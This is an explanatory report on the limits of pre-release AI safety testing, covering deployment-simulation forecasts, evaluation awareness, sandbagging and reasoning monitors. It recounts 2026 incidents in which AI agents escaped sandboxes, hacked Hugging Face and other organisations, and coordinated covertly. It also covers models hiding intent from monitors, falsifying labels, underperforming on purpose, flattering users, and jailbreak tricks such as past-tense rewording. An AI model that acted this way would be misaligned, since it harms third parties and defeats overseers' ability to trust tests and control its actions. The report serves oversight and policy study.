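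Testers also can't think of every way a model might fail. In another of the report's examples, rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. This trick is easy to test for once somebody has thought of it.

For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Established safety-critical industries often have to give such assurances.

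### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has produced the strongest reply to this pessimism. Its researchers took test prompts from conversations that people had already had with an older model, instead of inventing them. This method, called deployment simulation, directly addresses the rule of three's requirement that tests be representative.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for how common that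 fault will be after release. Once the model is out, the researchers grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. These included forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

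OpenAI's older method was to test each new model on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared how well this method and deployment simulation predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They concentrated on cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), and the older method in 7 (54%). When the researchers included smaller changes, the lead shrank to 20 of 27 cases against 16.

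Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. But anyone who knew the previous model's rates could probably have achieved a high correlation too, because some faults are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for instance, presented made-up facts as true about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content.

A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who assumes that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its errors in the others were large enough that it had no overall advantage. These are some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

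| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method was most useful for forecasting dishonesty about tool results, which more than tripled between the two models. The simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. A developer with that forecast could have delayed the release and retrained the model.

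The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times more common than forecast, and its rate tripled when the simulation had predicted a fall. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

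Assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would match its predecessor's would have given a better prediction than deployment simulation for calculator hacking and a far worse one for tool results. Deployment simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the two models' rates differed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them.

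The forecasts OpenAI registered just before releasing GPT-5.4 did not clearly beat either alternative. The researchers improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results used to judge them. After correcting some errors in the analysis, they found a modest advantage over the older method, but they do not treat that advantage as confirmed.

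The method can find faults that nobody had listed, which partly answers the objection about missing specifications. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the audit covered about 700,000 real conversations from after the release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that it should have detected any that appeared in at least 0.003% of the sample. This threshold is about seven times the limit the rule of three would give, mainly because they assumed the audit would detect a pattern only after ten examples. A fault just below the threshold could still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

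The main study left out conversations from business accounts, Codex and software built on OpenAI's models, as well as any chat with an attached file. Agents are harder to simulate than chats because what they do next depends on the files and websites they find. Testing an unreleased model on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model imitate the files and websites. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the imitating model had a copy of the code and records of earlier tool results. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the fake about half the time, which is no better than guessing. This result is promising for coding, but it does not show that the method can predict how an agent will behave in a hospital or a bank.

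Outside testers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, but they can make rougher forecasts from public ones. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An official could use this method to check whether a developer's published forecast was plausible, but probably not to catch a small exaggeration.

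### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues give this as a limit of their method. Over 100 million conversations, such a failure would happen about ten times.

Testers are more likely to find dangerous failures if they sample more heavily from the kinds of conversation that tend to produce them, but they have to know which kinds those are. Suppose that most dangerous failures come from the 1% of conversations that concern chemistry. Testers could draw half their sample from those conversations and then give each one less weight when they calculate the overall failure rate.

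A test normally records whether a prompt produced a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that it would, which might be one in a thousand for one prompt and one in a million for another, even if neither produced one in the test. They then tracked how the highest probability grew as they tried more prompts, and projected that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

An example with invented numbers shows the pattern they relied on. Suppose that the most effective of 100 prompts works with probability 10⁻⁴, and the most effective of 1,000 works with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or to three quarters of its size. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts, the forecasts are:

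| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the best prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no harmful reply and report a clean record. If the tester also knew each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply, they could warn that among 100,000 prompts, one will probably produce a harmful reply about once in 50 tries.

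Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but if the forecast is 1%, the true risk could easily be 0.1% or 10%. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and they did so about a third of the time across all the sample sizes they tried.

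The researchers could check their forecasts only for samples up to 1,000 times larger than their original samples. They expect the trend to continue into the billions, but nobody has enough test prompts to confirm it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the worst results in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But this was much easier than using a test set to forecast the worst results across all public use, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the whole set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each.

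### Why the forecasts don't cover determined attackers

All of these forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the ones in the sample. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary use over a few months. Most people keep asking for help with the same sorts of emails, homework and code, and OpenAI's largest errors came from its copy of the product rather than from changes in what users asked.

The forecasts even cover some misuse. Some ChatGPT users casually ask for help with crimes, so the sample includes such requests at roughly the rate people make them.

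Attackers who adapt can make a forecast too low, because they drop prompts that fail and look for new ones. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adjust to the model's replies. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts one harmful answer per million conversations, or 100 in 100 million. Then somebody posts a new jailbreak that works half the time, and people use it 10,000 times. That adds 5,000 harmful answers to the expected 100, even though the forecast was right about every kind of prompt in the sample. For this kind of use, how hard it is to find a jailbreak is a better guide to the risk than a failure rate.

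A new model can also change what people ask. If it is the first that can run laboratory equipment, for example, no earlier conversation will contain a request to do so. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would cope with such a jump in ability. The forecasts are therefore likely to be worst for the models that differ most from their predecessors, which are the ones officials most want to vet.

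## When a model can tell that it is being tested

The calculations about clean test records assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. If a model can tell when it is being tested, a test shows only how it behaves when it thinks it is being watched. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators then have to work out how it would behave unobserved.

A product that can detect when it is being tested can mislead regulators. In 2015 American officials found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it, because developers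 reward good behaviour in artificial training situations that closely resemble tests.

In the earlier example, 300 of every 1,000 models had a serious flaw, and the test caught 60% of them, so a model that passed had about a 15% chance of a serious flaw, down from 30% before testing. Suppose instead that all the flawed models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them. It then passes 240 flawed models and 665 sound ones, and a model that passes still has about a 27% chance of a serious flaw. If only half of the flawed models recognise the test, the chance is about 21%. Failing the test is useful evidence even when all the flawed models recognise it, because about 63% of the models that fail are flawed.

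### Noticing, behaving better and holding back

Researchers call a model's recognition of a test evaluation awareness. To demonstrate it, they only need to show that the model can tell tests from real use more often than chance would allow. Evaluation awareness does no harm by itself, and it doesn't prove that the model is deceiving its testers, though people sometimes treat it as proof. A model can recognize a test and still answer honestly, as a student can in an exam.

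Evidence that a model noticed a test doesn't show that it behaved better because it noticed. A model that remarks that a scenario looks artificial and refuses to delete a file might have refused anyway. To establish the cause, researchers have to compare its behaviour in the same situation when it recognises the test and when it doesn't.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly threatens capability tests. A model might fail a hacking task on purpose so that its developer releases it with weak safeguards. A low score doesn't prove sandbagging, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have used a poor method. Researchers need evidence that the model could have done better and that it held back deliberately.

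Testers usually respond to a low score on a capability test by trying more methods, which normally gets them closer to the model's true ability. Sandbagging also makes this less effective, because a model that recognises every attempt as a test could hold back each time.

### How often models notice

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

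In that experiment, researchers asked the models to look for tests, but by October 2025 models were raising the subject themselves. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. The model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Three measurements from late 2026 suggest that newer models more often notice that they are being tested. Two come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The third is Anthropic's, and cheema (2026) discusses it in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

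| Setting and sign of awareness | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage; written reasoning | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI; written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Anthropic's automated behaviour audit; internal activity linked to a choice | Claude Opus 5.5: 36% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |

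The table shows how much the setting matters. Astra mentioned testing over four times as often in scenarios Apollo designed to tempt it into misbehaving as in replays of ordinary coding work. The rows can't be used to compare Astra with Mythos 5.2 on awareness of testing, because each uses its own scenarios and definition.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose to 50.6% at the maximum reasoning setting, perhaps partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a test. In Anthropic's audit, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about testing than Claude Opus 4.6. According to the web page *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and a change in how the model phrased them than to any large change in its reasoning.

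The trend continued in November, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most behaviour tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), concluded from this that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes well beyond the published figures, which show signs of awareness in about half of samples at most. He also argued that tests are becoming more misleading, so an unchanged score may mean that the models' behaviour is getting worse. This is a reasonable worry, because greater awareness could hide such a decline if it improves a model's scores.

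### How far recognition could distort a result

Some notation helps to show how much recognition matters. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate *a* when it recognises a test and *u* when it doesn't. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

In real use the model seldom thinks that it is in a test, so its true rate is close to *u*.

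Suppose a model's true rate of misbehaviour is 1%, but it never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, the testers measure 0.6%, which is too low but still a useful warning. If it recognises 95%, they measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. If it recognises every test, they learn nothing about the true rate, however many tests they run.

Recognition at the rates in the table would therefore distort most results only moderately. The true rates could be higher, though, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

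### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

In the 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from a user. They found causal evidence that awareness of a test made at least some models take fewer covert actions, and that unawareness made them take more. The size of the effect may be quite different in the models of late 2026.

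For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried a simpler check. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags, about 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Astra's improvement on these tasks therefore doesn't seem to depend on the awareness it expressed, but this check can't remove tasks that Astra recognised as tests without saying so.

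OpenAI also distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from oversight gaming, in which it acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Another model reads the written reasoning and judges which has happened. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not show whether the reasoning changed the model's behaviour, because a model may write about its grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

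A model that recognises a test may still misbehave. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier way to get the answer in a system that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included passages about how the testers had built this trap, yet at maximum effort Sol attacked the system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it. Astra's reasoning about the test was mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks on two planted systems is limited evidence about anything else.

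Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts, comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator reviewed each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers still don't know how many of those choices would have been harmful if the model had been unaware of the test.

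### When recognition makes a model look worse

A model that thinks nothing is real may also behave worse, because misbehaving would then seem harmless. This may partly explain the UK AI Security Institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

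Other AI models produced every response from the test's simulated internet, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the test overstates the danger to real companies. The institute said it did not know how much this reasoning had influenced Astra and was running more experiments to find out.

Even if the innocent explanation is correct, a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real can do damage when it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. The institute pointed out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their task.

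### An evaluator that could not reach a conclusion

Apollo Research had access to a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and to its written reasoning for two of them. In one scenario, the model had to label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo did not treat this result as a dramatic improvement. It said that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved, because the model showed a high rate of awareness that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

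The test awareness that Astra expressed probably can't explain the whole improvement. Suppose it mentioned testing in 41% of the labelling runs, as it did across Apollo's samples, and falsified no labels in those runs. If it had behaved like Sol in the rest, it would have falsified labels in about 21% of all runs. So either Astra really was more honest in this scenario, or it recognised far more tests than it mentioned. Apollo's results don't show which explanation is right, and an official deciding whether to release the model would have needed to know.

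### How hard it is to prove sandbagging

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging. The experiment does not show that Astra has ever chosen to hide its abilities.

Testers who see only what a model does have little chance of telling whether it is failing on purpose, or sandbagging, because it can give the same wrong answer as a model that doesn't know the right one. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, for example, did slightly worse than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Mowshowitz said this made him worry about sandbagging, though more in general than because of those scores. A small drop could also be chance or a side effect of training for other skills, and testers can't tell which from the scores alone.

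Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, because models were getting better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. If that happened, a developer that sets safeguards by capability score would give a dangerous model too little protection.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that unrealistic responses from tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. For example, a simulated file system might contain contradictory dates. Testers can fix such mistakes once they notice them.

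But safety limits how realistic a test can be. The UK's AISI simulated every action in its tests of Astra so that nobody would be harmed, and Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

Testers can avoid invented scenarios by replaying real conversations. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring almost exactly as often as models did in real traffic. But it showed specific awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because several models had produced that traffic. It prefers to show another model a real session and a replay and have it pick the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly picked the replay 42.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from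 guessing. That is a good result for the simulation, but a more capable model may notice clues that Sol missed.

Replays also contain few of the situations that worry testers most. Ordinary users rarely give a model the chance to sabotage its developer's research, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test, however carefully the scenario is constructed. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, clear cases of test awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

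Developers could instead try to train a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, which says it is prudent to behave "as if the consequences may be real". If the training worked, a model's awareness of being tested would no longer make the test results unreliable. But to confirm that it had worked, testers would still need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

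### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Apollo and OpenAI found most of the awareness described above by reading it. This reasoning can reveal why a model refused or failed, which its actions often can't. It is useful only as long as the model writes down what influences its behaviour.

An experiment at OpenAI showed how easily training can make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). With too much of this training, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning alone would have thought it had become more honest.

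Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, yet Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. If the trend continues in later models, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

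UK AISI has seen the same problem more widely in its pre-release testing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Examining internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the changing numerical values inside its network. If they find a pattern that appears when a model recognises a test, they can look for it even when the model writes nothing about testing. They can also suppress the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently, which is close to a controlled comparison of its behaviour with and without recognising the test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic did both with Mythos Preview.

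These experiments can be hard to interpret because the pattern may represent something broader than recognition of a test, such as general suspicion or caution. If a model misbehaves more after researchers suppress the pattern, they may have revealed how the model acts when it doesn't think it is being tested, or they may just have made it less careful.

OpenAI is investigating monitors that use a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. But researchers can still interpret only part of what happens inside a large model, so they may miss forms of test recognition that they haven't learned to look for. For now, if they find signs that a model recognized a test, they have good reason to distrust a reassuring result, but finding none is weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

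## Risks before and after the testing period

Testers who examine a model at the point of release assume that it can do little harm before the public gets it, and that the model they tested is the one people will use. Both assumptions are weaker for AI than for most products.

### METR's case against waiting for release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI models are more like dangerous pathogens than cars. Crash-testing a car before sale is early enough because a badly designed car endangers hardly anyone until somebody drives it, but laboratories have to guard dangerous pathogens long before anyone uses them outside.

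Thieves could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and run the model without the developer's safeguards. That risk lasts as long as the developer stores the weights, even if nobody is using the model. Employees could secretly misuse a model for their own ends. While it is still in training or working for staff, an AI agent could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company.

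METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. It also called for better security for the weights, monitoring of internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It considered release testing probably necessary but not sufficient.

Models inside a company may also have fewer protections than the public versions. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters in September 2026 that these models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He added that the evaluations developers publish may not represent how they have used the model.

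METR's argument was mostly a prediction when METR published it. The incidents of 2026 support METR's concern about agents acting in ways nobody intended. They involved no theft or dishonest employees, so they are not evidence about those risks.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had left safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests and without the standard instructions and automatic review that restrain the company's public products.

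The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. According to OpenAI's August technical report, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of the server instances that deliver Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other services.

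The agents were looking for the answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. They held these discussions on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

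OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken over the package service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

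Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models only on July 20, after another alert. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

OpenAI then shut down the research model and related models and tightened the isolation of its research systems. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding work, to cover training and testing. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the right people also received the June alert and let the test continue.

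In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reported.

Testing before release would not have covered the research model, because it had no release date. OpenAI now plans to run behaviour tests on models that only its own staff use.

### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag exercise. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect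 the public versions.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | Broke in after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and several hundred rows of data at a company that shared its fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
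| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, then a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

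In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since Claude had apparently believed everything was simulated. In a later, more thorough assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes its models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

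Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These percentages come from a simulation, so they may not match the models' behaviour on the real internet.

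Anthropic also hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners that run unprotected models, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. Its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. But a separate monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation and the monitor classified it as one too.

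Meta disclosed its own case on August 5. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed that company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular, which had also run this test, told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The company said it had no open issues left and was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

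Much less is public about Meta's case than about the other two. Meta said it was investigating, but Reuters did not report how the company had noticed the break-in or which safeguards were off. A U.S. Senate letter to Meta (2026) includes questions about the company's real-time detection and how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

### Faulty test environments or a changed barrier

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Thallam (2026) blames the failures on faulty test environments and rejects the idea that the models outsmarted the people overseeing them. He says cybersecurity standards that were already several years old would have prevented the failures. He suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

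He is mostly right about Anthropic and Meta. Their models went through an open connection that nobody had checked, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its cases. His explanation fits OpenAI less well, because its agents discovered a flaw that even the software's maker didn't know about. Still, OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a shared service and let a test continue after an alert, and an agent wouldn't have needed exceptional ability to exploit either mistake.

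The models got out because they were poorly isolated, but that doesn't explain what they did next. A locked-down network would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing malicious software, but Anthropic would then have known less about how reckless the model was. Customers will deliberately give similar models internet access.

As the incidents show, models now do real damage before anyone decides whether to release them. This partly supports Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who thinks release is no longer the important barrier. But release still matters a great deal for misuse, because it gives millions of strangers, including some criminals, access to a model. Developers therefore need one check before they first give a model tools and a network connection, and another before release.

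Thallam's argument similarly implies that if old security standards would have prevented the break-ins, somebody has to make sure that developers and their testing partners follow those standards during development. The American framework gives the government access to a model shortly before its release to trusted partners, which is too late to inspect the sandbox where the developer tested it.

### What changes after release

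OpenAI's investigation also found that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the instructions and software it is given. In preliminary experiments, the company gave its models the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product. Their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of what it had been with the plainer test instructions.

That result is reassuring about Codex, but a customer can also make a model less safe. A business that buys access to a model writes its own instructions and connects its own tools, and it might leave out the developer's safeguards. Tests of the developer's version therefore can't show much about the customer's version.

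New tools also create new ways to do harm. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees worried that the company's Muse agent was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. According to Constantin's *An extreme privacy violation* (2026), the posts described the agent reading Signal messages and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents, and a few staff complaints can't show how common the problem is.

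Customers can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards somewhat. That model is now very old. A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can screen the examples and test the result, but few customers would think to repeat the safety tests themselves.

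Developers also keep changing their models after release. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and went ahead. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

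OpenAI said afterwards that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had probably made the model more sycophantic. The trial was a poor safeguard against this because people often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model could score better. The company has since treated such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

The GPT-4o case shows the value of being able to withdraw a released model. OpenAI could replace the model for everyone within days because it ran on the company's servers.

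### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anybody can download the model and run it on their own computers. Most of the protections described so far don't work on these open-weight models. The developer can't force users to run its classifiers, doesn't see their conversations and has no accounts to ban. The downloaded model still has its safety training, but users can remove that training by fine-tuning the model on examples that nobody screens.

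A developer can't recall a model once its weights are published. When the Commerce Department objected to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every customer. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order could have stopped further official downloads but not the use of copies people already had.

As a hypothetical example, suppose testers miss a flaw that does one unit of harm a day. If the developer runs the model itself and fixes the flaw after 30 days, the total is 30 units. If the model is open-weight and criminals keep using downloaded copies for three years, the total is more than 1,000 units. A missed flaw therefore does far more harm in an open-weight model, and the test before release is the last one that can prevent that harm.

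Testers would also have to measure what the model can do after a skilled person has fine-tuned it to cause harm, because how well its built-in refusals resist jailbreaks matters little if an attacker can remove them. Like any capability test, this would set only a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

In August 2026, officials told developers that the voluntary tests under the US framework would not cover open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the discussions.

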